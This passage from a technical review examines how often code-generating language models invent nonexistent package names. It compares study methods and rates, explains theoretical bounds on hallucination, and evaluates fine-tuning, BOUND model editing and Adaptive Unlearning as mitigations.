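The methods differ too much to be confident of this. Spracklen and colleagues obtained nearly four package names per code sample, mostly by asking the models to list packages. Churilov obtained about 0.7 per answer, from the code and install commands alone. When Spracklen and colleagues asked which packages would help with a task, they told the model to begin its reply with a package name, even if the task needed none. This instruction could easily have produced false names that would never have appeared in ordinary code.

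There is some evidence that it did. In 2024, Stack Overflow questions led to higher hallucination rates than the machine-written prompts in 29 of 30 tests, each covering one model in one language. In 2026, the same questions led to lower rates for all five models. Many of them don't need a package, so a method that demands one might be expected to produce more hallucinations on them. Newer models may also have seen more of the answers in training.

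Two studies of older open models show how much the measured rate can depend on the method. Spracklen et al. and Djire et al. both tested DeepSeek's 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter coding models, though perhaps not the same versions. The smaller model's Python rate was 13.6% in the 2024 study and 35.6% in the 2026 study. The larger model's JavaScript rate was 24.1% in the 2024 study and 10.2% in the 2026 study. Both gaps are far wider than the 1.4 points between the best and worst of Churilov's five models.

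The comparison shows only that leading commercial models named a false package in a few percent of mentions in 2024, and that leading models still did so in early 2026. It does not show whether the rate has risen or fallen by a point or two. Running one of the 2024 models through Churilov's extraction and checks would give a much better answer, but he tested only the newer models.

### Small models and other languages

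Small models remain much worse. Djire and colleagues asked eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. They ran the models at a temperature of 1, so the answers were fairly random. The share of false names varied widely:

| Language | Lowest rate among the eight models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.1% | 35.6% |
| JavaScript | 7.6% | 40.4% |
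| Ruby | 24.2% | 53.9% |
| Rust | 18.5% | 63.1% |

Within each family, larger models hallucinated much less often. The overall rate for Google's Gemma 3 was 38.2% with 1 billion parameters and 18.4% with 4 billion, and the DeepSeek and Qwen families improved by similar amounts.

Krishna and colleagues tested 11 models in JavaScript, Rust and Python, and measured the share of answers with at least one false package name. GPT-4o's rate was 1.8% in JavaScript, 11.0% in Rust and 3.5% in Python. An NVIDIA model with 70 billion parameters had a lower rate in JavaScript and Rust, at 0.22% in each. IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 reached 46.2% in Python. Prompts that deliberately asked for packages that did not exist produced false names nearly twice as often as ordinary requests.

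Three of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B in Python, and their results are a good illustration of why rates from different studies should not be put in a single ranking:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | Answers with at least one false name | 5.5% |
| Djire and colleagues | False names among all recommended packages | 24.5% |
| Raj and Sahu | Prompts for which the detector accepted neither of two attempts | 28.7% |

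Raj and Sahu's figure includes packages that exist but look suspicious, and about a third of their prompts were meant to trick the model. The model failed on 0% to 10% of routine requests in several categories, but on 73% of the prompts in the hardest category.

The evidence on Rust, whose packages are called crates, is harder to interpret. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) extracted 48,494 crate names from code generated by six models and classed 22.23% as false. Rates ranged from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus. Unlike in the other studies, model size hardly mattered. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder had a rate of 20.4% with half a billion parameters and 20.1% with 32 billion.

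That uniformity may come partly from the method. Zheng and colleagues report that 45.47% of the false names were real Rust modules that the models had treated as crates. Leaving these out would lower the rate to roughly 12%. Some of them may not have been mistakes. A program that has imported Rust's standard `thread` module can correctly write `thread::spawn`, but a rule that takes the first part of such an expression as a crate name would count `thread` as a hallucination. Five of the ten most common false names also look like ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front, perhaps because the extraction program misread a tab character.

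These names also pose a less direct danger than in Python. Zheng and colleagues point out that mentioning a crate in Rust code does not download it. A developer or an agent must also add it to the project's list of dependencies.

### Newer models and coding agents

There seems to be no published package hallucination rate for any model released after April 2026 or for coding agents doing ordinary work, and the closest recent studies measure something else.

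*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave 60 programming tasks to agents running two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents chose an outdated version of a package in 29% of the valid runs with Opus and 39% with DeepSeek. The paper did not measure how often the agents invented a package. Its tasks came from the most downloaded packages in each registry, so they would have been an easy test of hallucination anyway.

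Their results do suggest why rates for chat models may not apply to agents. In Python and JavaScript, the agents usually added packages with commands that consult the registry, and they never got an outdated version. Such a command would also fail on an unregistered name, and the agent could then correct itself. An agent might therefore leave fewer false names in a finished project than a chat model does in its answers.

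*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes experiments on a related problem, in which an agent has to set up a project that needs a package it cannot obtain. The missing package is part of the project from the start, so the experiments do not show how often an agent would invent a package itself.

Requests for packages that don't exist produce much higher hallucination rates than ordinary questions. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on requests that no program could satisfy. When a request named a plausible but nonexistent package or software feature, models with at most 7 billion parameters went along with it 88% of the time, and models with at least 80 billion did so 61% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted all 22 of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages it was asked to use. In Churilov's test, which used ordinary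 questions, under 5% of the packages the same model named did not exist.

The wording of the request made a large difference. The models detected 86% of misspelled package names, but they wrote code for 94% of invented names with plausible spellings. A model with a low hallucination rate on ordinary questions may therefore still write code for a false name that a user found elsewhere and asks how to use.

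### Three meanings of "eliminate"

A claim that a method eliminates package hallucination could mean that a model produced no false names in a test. None of the models above did this, and one that did could still invent packages in use. If a model gives no false names in *n* independent answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a test as large as Churilov's, with 39,969 prompts per model, that limit is about 75 answers per million. A service that gave ten million coding answers a day could then produce up to about 750 a day with a false name. This calculation assumes that users ask the same sorts of questions as the test. A model could also score zero by refusing every request.

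A stronger claim is that the model can never write the name of a nonexistent package, whatever the prompt. No test can establish this, because nobody can try every prompt. Further training is also unlikely to achieve it, because training makes some words less probable but normally leaves every word possible. A guarantee needs a mechanism, such as constrained decoding, that blocks every name outside a permitted list. Even this guarantees only that each name is on the list, which may include an attacker's package.

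Users care most about preventing successful attacks. A false package name does no harm if nobody can register it or if a later check stops the installation, so this doesn't require a hallucination rate of zero. Even a rate of zero would not be enough, since a model can recommend a malicious package that really exists. To measure whether attacks succeed, researchers would need data on what people and agents installed and what those packages did, which a count of false names in model answers doesn't include.

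## Why training leaves some false names behind

No model in these studies had a hallucination rate of zero, and theory gives some reason to expect false names from any model that answers from memory. The best-known result covers models that have only learned to predict text. It doesn't rule out a rate of zero for the assistants people use, but it shows what a model would have to give up to reach zero.

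### Writing valid names and recognising them

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on how often a base model writes something false. They use the model to judge answers, accepting an answer if the model gives it a high enough probability. If these judgments are often wrong, the model must also write many false answers.

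The simplest case is a model that writes a single package name, with no prompt. The limit is then

*g* ≥ 2*j* − *V*/*E* − δ

where:

- *g* is the share of the names the model writes that are false.
- *V* is the number of real names, and *E* is the number of plausible false ones.
- *j* is the model's error rate as a judge. Half of the names in the test come from the training text, in proportion to how often they appear there. The other half are false names picked at random. The judge accepts a name if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/*E*.
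- δ (delta) measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match the training text. Take every name with a probability above 1/*E*. δ is the difference between how often the model writes these names and how often they appear in the training text.

Suppose there are 1,000 real names and 100,000 plausible false ones, so the judge accepts any name with a probability above 1 in 100,000. It accepts the common packages, which make up 90% of mentions in the training text, and rejects the rare ones, which make up the other 10%. It also accepts 2% of the false names. The judge is wrong about 10% of the real half of the test and 2% of the false half, so *j* is 6%. *V*/*E* is 1%. If δ is 2%, the limit is 12% − 1% − 2%, so at least 9% of the names the model writes are false.

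Some false names remain after training because a well-calibrated model has to leave some probability for rare packages, which do appear in the training text. If the model can't tell which rare names are real, most of that probability goes to false ones.

The result assumes that the training text contains no false names. Real text does contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to make the model produce more false names. The result also requires that false names greatly outnumber real ones. For a model that answers questions, *V* becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question and *E* the smallest number of plausible false ones, so the limit is weaker if many packages would do the same job.

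The most important condition is that δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better by adjusting its probabilities. Later training may not keep it small. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

A model can avoid the limit by giving up calibration. Suppose the model in the example wrote only the common packages. Its error rate as a judge would be 5%, because it would still reject the rare real names, and δ would be 10%. The limit would be 10% − 1% − 10%, which is below zero, so it would no longer require any false names. This model would never write a false name, but it would never recommend a rare package either. Spracklen and colleagues' advice that models should keep to well-known packages is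 a milder version of this trade-off.

### Packages that appear once in the training text

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), makes the limit easier to estimate for facts that follow no pattern, such as what a stranger had for lunch. It uses a statistical method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 2% of the observations in a large sample are of things seen exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of something new is also about 2%. A calibrated model should therefore assign about 2% of its probability to facts that are absent from its training data. The training data doesn't show which of the absent claims are true, and nearly all of them are false.

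With 99% probability over the choice of training text, their limit is

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of observations. The formula also assumes that no unseen claim is far more likely to be true than the others. That is only roughly right for package names, which often follow conventions.

We can apply this to packages by treating each mention of a package as an observation that it exists. Suppose the training text mentions Python packages 20 million times, and 400,000 packages appear just once, so that these single mentions make up 2% of the total. With PyPI's 857,000 names as the facts and an assumed 100 billion plausible false names, the last two terms come to 0.26% and 0.16%. At least 1.6% of the model's package mentions would then be false, less any miscalibration. If the text mentioned packages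 200 million times and still had 400,000 that appeared once, their share would be only 0.2% and the lower limit would fall to zero.

Nobody seems to have published the real count of packages seen only once. It may well be low, because it can't exceed the total number of packages. Kalai and Vempala made a similar point about the titles of research articles, which models are known to invent. Authors advertise their articles, so most titles appear in several places, and there is no statistical need for a model to get them wrong unless they are very recent. Packages also tend to appear repeatedly, on registry pages, in documentation and in other projects' dependency lists. The limit therefore explains errors about obscure or brand-new packages better than errors about popular ones. Kalai and Vempala suggested limited model capacity as another possible cause of errors about facts that appear often.

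The theory also counts a statement as a fact, whether or not it is true, if it belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes, as *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, points out. A false package name that many tutorials repeat would count as a fact, so the limit does not cover false names that a model has copied.

### Saying "I don't know", or learning the whole list

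Neither paper concludes that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, makes the same argument. Kalai and Vempala add that a model could consult a database while it answers, even one built only from its own training text. However, the model could still hallucinate if it guessed when the search found nothing.

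In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen and colleagues cite this theory as one reason to doubt that package hallucination will disappear as models improve. The theory supports the narrower claim that better pretraining alone is unlikely to remove it. So far, measurements are consistent with that claim. The larger models that Djire and colleagues tested did better than the smaller ones but still invented names.

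Package names also differ from birthdays and lunches in that the complete list is public and finite, so a model could in principle learn it. Besides PyPI's 857,000 names, there were about 4.2 million on npm in July 2026, according to Churilov. (The 2024 figure of 5.1 million for npm came from a separate index, Libraries.io, so npm has not necessarily shrunk.)

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculated that a model that accepts every item on such a list, and wrongly accepts a small share *f* of everything else, needs at least log₂(1/*f*) bits of memory per listed item. Accepting only one false name in a million would take about 20 bits per real name, or 13 megabytes for PyPI and npm together. In Guo and Li's experiments, small models trained from scratch stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the list would take up about 50 million parameters,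 less than 1% of a model with 8 billion.

The main obstacle is therefore how a model uses its memory, rather than its size. It has to store grammar, programming and everything else in its training text, and Guo and Li argue that common patterns take priority because they do more to improve its predictions. They describe an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which a model with about 253 million parameters was trained on invented personal profiles. It correctly answered only about 40% of questions about people who appeared four times in training, and gave fluent but false details for the rest.

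Guo and Li explain this as a result of limited memory. Under a standard measure of prediction error, the best strategy is then to be highly confident about every real item and equally confident about some false ones, rather than to forget some real items. They tested this by training tiny models on 15,145 random strings of letters, and by fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model on 10,000 ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes, much as a false package name may start with a familiar word. In both tests, the results came fairly close to the theoretical optimum. The larger model's earlier training helped it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off between memory and errors.

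If a model assigns the same confidence to real and false names, it can't remove the false ones by discarding low-confidence names. This is the theoretical worst case, but several models in the 2024 study could recognise most of their own false names when asked.

Guo and Li also prove that accepting no false items requires either unlimited memory or rejecting everything, but this holds only as the number of possible false items grows without limit. For today's registries, a plain text file of 5.1 million names at 15 characters each would take up about 76 megabytes. The list is hard to learn in practice because ordinary training gives a model little reward for storing it exactly.

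### Packages newer than the training data

Even a model that had learned every package name on PyPI would soon be out of date. PyPI gains more than 900 projects a day by Larson's count, or about 330,000 a year, though it soon removes some of them. *PackMonitor* (2026) raises the same problem for fine-tuning, which needs examples that contain no false names. Such examples are expensive to assemble and hard to keep up to date.

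A model that has never seen a package can leave it out, which would make its advice out of date but not false. But when a user asks about a new tool or topic, the model may guess a package name that doesn't exist.

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that models made up package names more often when prompted about recent topics. They compared Stack Overflow questions from 2023 with older ones, and prompts based on the most downloaded packages of 2023 with prompts based on packages that were popular earlier. The average difference was 10%, though they don't make clear whether this means 10 percentage points or a tenth of the rate. They attributed it at least partly to models learning nothing after their training ends. One sentence in their paper gives the higher rate to the older material, but this must be a slip, because the sentences around it and the summary of the results all give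 the higher rate to recent topics.

Churilov's results cast some doubt on this explanation. He reused the same prompts in 2026, when the training data of his five models presumably covered 2023 well. The prompts about 2023 still produced more false names for every model:

| Type of prompt | Older topics | Topics from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 2.28% | 3.10% |
| Prompts written by a language model | 4.79% | 5.44% |

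These are shares of all package mentions, with the five models combined. The training cutoff can't explain the whole difference if the difference persists after the topics are no longer new. Packages that became popular in 2023 may still appear less often in the training text than older popular packages, which would fit the argument about rare packages. The questions from 2023 may also be harder.

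Packages that have disappeared from PyPI matter much less. Spracklen and colleagues expected models to recommend packages that were there when the training text was written but gone by 2024. They found 12,871 such packages, but the models had named only 133 of them, which made up 0.17% of the distinct false Python names.

### Why models guess

If a model can avoid false names by admitting that it doesn't know, developers could train it to do so after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a package name can expect 0.3 points if it guesses and none if it abstains, so guessing is always better. A version of the paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026),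 repeats the argument.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which has models repair real software and runs the project's own tests on the result. A repair that fails because it depends on a nonexistent package scores zero, the same as no repair, so the model loses nothing by guessing a package name.

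They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6. (At 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.)

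Developers compete on these tests and probably choose training methods that raise the scores, but the effect of this incentive on package names is unknown. Nobody seems to have trained two otherwise identical models under the two kinds of grading and compared how many packages they invent.

### What abstention costs

OpenAI gives an example of the possible gain from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

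| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, had an error rate 49 percentage points lower than the older model's, and its rate of correct answers was only two points lower. That looks like a very good trade, although the models differ in more than how often they abstain. The newer model was still wrong in 54% of the answers it gave, so a model can abstain often without abstaining at the right times. Similarly, GPT-5.4-mini refused the most prompts in Churilov's study but had the highest mention-level rate.

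Guo and Li's formula gives a rough idea of the price for package names. Suppose a model has 5 bits of memory for each real name. These are the lowest error rates it could achieve:

| Real names it rejects | False names it accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.02% |

If the model rejected a tenth of the real packages, it would make half as many errors. To make false names very rare, it would have to reject half of the real packages, and a user who needed one of those would get no help. That user might search the registry, which is safer than installing a guess but takes longer, or might ask another model that guesses more often.

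A model can withhold a package name without refusing the whole task. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as alternatives to a flat "I don't know". A coding assistant could write the function, use the standard library, recommend a better-known package or describe what to search for. Abstaining therefore makes an answer less useful for code, but by a smaller amount than for a question about someone's birthday, where usually only the date is useful.

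### The names that all five models invent

Churilov found 104 false names that all five of his models produced, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. They are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct false names in his study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 false mentions, or 42%. The theoretical limits above don't explain this much agreement, since independent guesses about rare packages would seldom match, so these names probably have other causes.

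One of the two explanations Churilov suggests is shared training text. Tutorials, posts and documentation often refer to a package by its import name or an informal name instead of the name developers need to install it. Companies collect much of the same public text, so their models learn the same wrong name. This would be an error in the data, and the mathematical results assume the data has no errors.

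The other cause is that models apply a naming convention too broadly. Ember's `@ember/service` module comes with Ember's main package, but its name has the same form as many npm package names, so a model may infer that it is a separate package and tell the user to install it. Four of the 16 shared npm names are of this kind. Outsiders can't register these four because the prefix belongs to Ember's developers, but the security company Socket judged that outsiders could register the other 12.

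Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one character away from the name of a real package, and Churilov found that 81 are within two characters. This could mean that the models are reproducing real names with small errors. The evidence is weak, though, because with millions of registered names, many invented ones will be close to a real one by chance.

Churilov also measured the overlap between each pair of models, dividing the number of false names that both had invented by the number that at least one had invented. The average was 22%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, at 34%, with 344 names in common. He could not tell whether the overlap came from shared text or similar naming habits. Searching a public collection of training text for the 104 names would help, since a name that appears there in an install command is more likely to have been copied than inferred.

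In either case, each company's model acquires the false name separately, so further training by one company does not remove it from the others' models. That company might also have to repeat the training, because a new model trained from scratch on the same public text could learn the name again. Correcting the tutorials and documentation could help every company's future models, but only with names that come from such text. It would not change models already in use.

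## Changing the weights: fine-tuning, editing and unlearning

A developer can reduce package hallucination in an existing model by training it further, and researchers have tested three ways to do this. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Model editing adjusts a small part of the network that seems to affect the choice between real and false package names. Unlearning repeatedly finds the false names the model writes and trains it not to write them. Each method has cut the rate by more than half on at least one model, but none has reached zero, and the gains are smaller when the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

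### Fine-tuning on filtered answers

Spracklen and colleagues tested fine-tuning in their 2024 study. They took the answers from their main experiment, removed the hallucinated names and used the remaining 560,000 samples as training data. Some samples trained the model to list the packages needed to run a piece of code, and others trained it to list packages that would help with a programming question.

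The dataset's 560,000 samples probably came from many models, since each model produced only about 38,400 package lists, two for each of about 19,200 Python prompts. These models included GPT-4 Turbo, which hallucinated least. A model fine-tuned on this dataset therefore probably learned from other models' answers as well as its own, and part of the gain may have come from copying better models.

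The researchers chose two small open models, one that had done relatively well in the main experiment and one that had done badly:

| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate before | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Hallucination rate after | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| HumanEval score before | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| HumanEval score after | 25.3% | 16.4% |

DeepSeek's new rate was lower than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, but the model also became worse at coding. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the number it solved at the first attempt fell from about 84 to about 41. Spracklen and colleagues point out that its new score is still close to that of Mistral 7B, another open model. Even so, few people would accept such a loss in a model they use for writing code.

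The researchers did not establish why the score fell. One likely reason is that every training answer was a list of package names, so fine-tuning trained the model only to write short lists, not programs. Mixing ordinary code into the training data might have prevented some of the damage.

The paper also does not describe a separate set of test prompts. The training data came from the prompts of the main experiment. If the researchers used the same prompts to measure the final rates, the training data already included acceptable answers to them.

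Testing on training prompts can make fine-tuning look much better than it is, as a later and much smaller experiment shows. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on 50 prompts and tested it on those prompts and on 541 new ones. The hallucination rate fell from 40.9% to 1.9% on the training prompts, but only from 44.1% to 21.4% on the new ones. Across three models, the average reduction on new prompts was 37.8%. Training on 560,000 samples should generalise better than training on 50 prompts, so this result does not refute the 2.66%.

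Fine-tuning of this kind also never shows the model a false name as an example of what to avoid. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training on good answers raises the probability of the tokens in them. Other tokens become less likely only because the probabilities must add up to one. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes this lack of an explicit negative signal as a general weakness of fine-tuning on examples. Both newer methods add a penalty for false names.

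### Editing five matrices

Liu and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Huawei, developed BOUND, an editing method that tries to make real package names more likely and false ones less likely across many questions. Most earlier editing methods replace one fact with another, such as the name of a country's president, but a question about packages has no single correct answer to insert.

A language model has a stack of layers, each of which contains several large matrices of weights. BOUND considers seven matrices in each layer, so a model with 32 layers has 224 candidates. It selects five of them as follows:

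1. The model reads a prompt that often leads it to invent packages. The researchers know from its earlier answers which of the names it suggests are real.
2. They look at the scores the model gives to possible first tokens of its answer and calculate a risk score, *R*.
3. They calculate how much *R* would change if each weight changed slightly, multiply that by the weight itself, and average the absolute values within each matrix.
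4. They repeat this for other prompts and keep the five matrices with the highest averages.

The risk score is

*R* = LSE(scores of false names) − λ × LSE(scores of real names)

LSE (log-sum-exp) is a smooth version of the highest score in a group, and λ sets how much the real names count. If λ is 1, one false name with a score of 5 and one real name with a score of 3 give an *R* of 2. A high *R* means that the model favours the false names. Because the score covers only the start of the answer, it can't distinguish a false name from a real one that begins with the same token. It is still a useful guide, since the final hallucination rate was 43% higher when the researchers picked five matrices at random instead.

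BOUND then keeps the original matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each, using a common technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix.

The training balances three aims: making the real packages in the model's earlier answers more likely, making false names less likely, and discouraging changes to the model's predictions on other prompts about real packages. Each false name adds a penalty of −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of writing it. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1%.

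To find suitable prompts, Liu and colleagues took machine-written Python prompts from the 2024 study and put each one to the model five times. They kept those for which more than half of the answers contained a false name. They trained on 50 prompts at a time, repeated this with four different sets of 50, and tested the results on the remaining prompts. The table gives the false share of all recommended packages, in percent:

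| Model | Original, new prompts | Fine-tuned, new prompts | Edited, training prompts | Edited, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 44.1 | 21.4 | 7.5 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 35.5 | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.6 | 25.7 | 5.3 | 9.3 |

On new prompts, editing cut the hallucination rate by 65.4% on average, compared with 37.8% for fine-tuning on the same data. The share of answers with at least one false name fell from 86% to 31%. The prompts were difficult, so the remaining rates would be lower in ordinary use, but Liu and colleagues did not test an ordinary mix of questions.

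Chance probably explains little of the gain. Prompts selected for a high hallucination rate will often have a slightly lower rate on a second test by chance, but MEMIT, an older editing method that barely changed the models' answers, lowered the rate on the same prompts by only about 6%.

### Fewer false names or fewer names?

To check that the edited models had not simply stopped naming packages, Liu and colleagues also measured the share of answers that contained at least one real package. With BOUND, the average share on new prompts rose slightly, from 80.5% to 82.3%, although Qwen3's share fell from 79.9% to 74.3%. ROME, another older editing method, largely destroyed Llama's ability to recommend packages, and the model named a real one in only 1.5% of its answers.

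The effect of BOUND was much weaker on tasks other than the one used in training, which was to list useful packages. These are averages over the three models, with the last two rows based on a sample of 100 new prompts per model:

| Task | Original rate | Rate after editing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| List useful packages | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65.4% |
| Write `pip install` commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
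| Write code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 12.8% |

Developers usually ask for code rather than a list of packages, so the last row may be closest to what they would notice. But it probably understates the improvement. To check the code, the researchers extracted its import names and asked the original, unedited model which package each belonged to, so any package the original model invented counted as an error by the edited model. Liu and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the result in that row, that many hallucinations in code start with an invented import, which training on package lists affects less directly.

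Fine-tuning did worse on these tasks. The fine-tuned Llama had a hallucination rate of zero for both `pip install` commands and code, but only because it named almost no packages. Qwen3 also stopped giving usable install commands. These results are consistent with the view that training on package lists can damage a model's other abilities. But DeepSeek named real packages in its code about as often as before, so the damage isn't inevitable with such a small training set.

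BOUND did little harm to general coding ability, with most HumanEval scores changing by less than two percentage points. Finding and training the corrections took under two minutes on average on a server with high-end graphics processors. The corrections took up 731 kilobytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned model.

Liu and colleagues removed each part of the training in turn to see what it contributed. With the complete method, the hallucination rate was 15.1% on the 100-prompt samples. Without the reward for real names, the models mostly stopped naming packages, and only 15% of answers contained a real one. Without the penalty for false names, the hallucination rate was 56.5%, higher than the original models' rate of about 44%. Rewarding real names alone seems to have encouraged the models to guess more. Without the term that limits other changes, the rate was 56.4%.

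### How Adaptive Unlearning works

Researchers first developed unlearning to remove known material from a model, such as somebody's private data. The developer starts with a fixed list of things the model should forget. Nobody has a full list of the package names a model might invent, and the names can change as training changes the model. Adaptive Unlearning, which Spracklen and colleagues describe in *LLM Ghostbusters*, therefore searches for new false names throughout training. It works in a loop:

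1. The current model answers each prompt several times. It writes code and then lists the packages that the code requires.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list and labels the tokens in the answer.
3. The model trains on the same labelled answers many times before it writes new ones. The main runs used 20 passes.
4. When a prompt no longer produces false names, or after five rounds, the model rewrites it in different words. The new version has to describe the same task and need the same packages. Each prompt goes through up to six rewrites.

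The labels divide the tokens into three classes. Suppose the model writes "Install requests and PLACEHOLDER-NAME", where `requests` is a real package:

| Part of the answer | Class | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| "Install", "and" | Context | Keeps the wording stable |
| `requests` | Valid | Raises its probability |
| `PLACEHOLDER-NAME` | Hallucinated | Lowers its probability |

Training tries to make a combined error measure, called the loss, as small as possible:

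loss = 1.00 × CE(valid) + 1.25 × NPO(hallucinated) + 1.00 × CE(context)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss in language-model training. For each token it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token, so reducing it makes the token more likely.

NPO stands for negative preference optimization. For a false name, it can be written as

log(1 + (*p*ₙ / *p*ₒ)^β)

where *p*ₙ is the name's probability now, *p*ₒ is its probability in the original model, and β controls the strength of the penalty. With β set to 1, the penalty is 0.69 at the start, when the two probabilities are equal. It is about 0.10 once the name is ten times rarer and 0.01 once it is a hundred times rarer. The pressure therefore fades as the name disappears. An older method, gradient ascent, keeps pushing the probability down without limit, which can damage related abilities until the model writes gibberish.

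The context term was essential. In an early version, Spracklen and colleagues did not train the model on ordinary words and punctuation. The model lost much of its coding ability and sometimes repeated itself without stopping.

Because each token belongs to one class, the method never pushes the same token's probability both up and down in the same place. It can still have side effects if a false name shares tokens with a real one or matches a variable name in someone's code. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not measure it.

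### What Adaptive Unlearning achieved

They tested the method on two DeepSeek coding models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. To measure the hallucination rate, they asked the models which packages a program required and which would be useful, then calculated the share of the names given that were false. The coding score is an average over HumanEval, the similar test MBPP, and stricter versions of both. The table also includes gradient ascent, the strongest rival method, and two partial versions of Adaptive Unlearning. All figures are percentages.

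| Method | 7B hallucination rate | 7B coding score | 16B hallucination rate | 16B coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.23 | 66.98 | 27.75 | 77.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20 | 66.95 | 13.75 | 77.35 |
| Reinforcing valid names only | 12.06 | 68.12 | 24.08 | 63.95 |
| Suppressing false names only | 12.42 | 68.70 | 7.11 | 61.97 |
| Full Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56 | 68.57 | 6.13 | 73.17 |

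The full method cut the rate by 88% on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one. The smaller model's average coding score rose slightly, mostly because its HumanEval score improved, but its score on the stricter version of MBPP fell by about three points. The larger model lost about four points on average and nearly eight on HumanEval.

Spracklen and colleagues suggest that the larger model did worse because it is a mixture of experts. It uses only about 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for any one token, so each part of the network receives an uneven training signal. They did not test this explanation.

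Gradient ascent cut the hallucination rate by two thirds on the 7B model and by half on the 16B model, with almost no loss of coding ability. On the 16B model, the new method lowered the rate by a further 7.6 points but lost 4.2 points in coding, and a developer would have to decide whether that trade is worth making. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because its learning rate on the 7B model was five times that of gradient ascent, and the researchers restarted its 16B run for another 12 hours to get its best result.

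On the smaller model, reinforcing valid names and suppressing false ones each removed a little over 40% of the hallucinations alone, and the combination worked far better than either. On the larger model, suppression accounted for nearly all of the reduction, but without reinforcement the coding score fell by more than 15 points.

More training did not always help. With a single pass over each set of answers, the 7B model's rate was 13.8%. It fell to 4.0% with 14 passes and rose to 5.7% with 20. Rewriting the prompts had a similar pattern, with a rate of 10.7% without rewrites, 3.9% with six and 6.3% with ten. (Another passage in the paper gives 12.7% for training without rewrites.)

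Spracklen and colleagues also measured how far training had shifted the models' predictions, using KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions haven't changed. For the 7B model, it was 0.08 on code and 1.42 on questions about packages. They present this 18-to-1 ratio as evidence that the change is confined to package names. However, the divergence on general instructions was 0.99, about 70% as large as on packages. The coding scores wouldn't reveal a problem with how the model handles those instructions.

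### Twenty tasks in different words

The 88% reduction comes from a narrow test. Spracklen and colleagues selected 20 prompts because they produced many hallucinations, and trained the models on them. They then tested the models on 40 prompts, two new versions of each original written by ChatGPT. These exact prompts were not in the training data, but the models had been trained on the same 20 tasks in several wordings.

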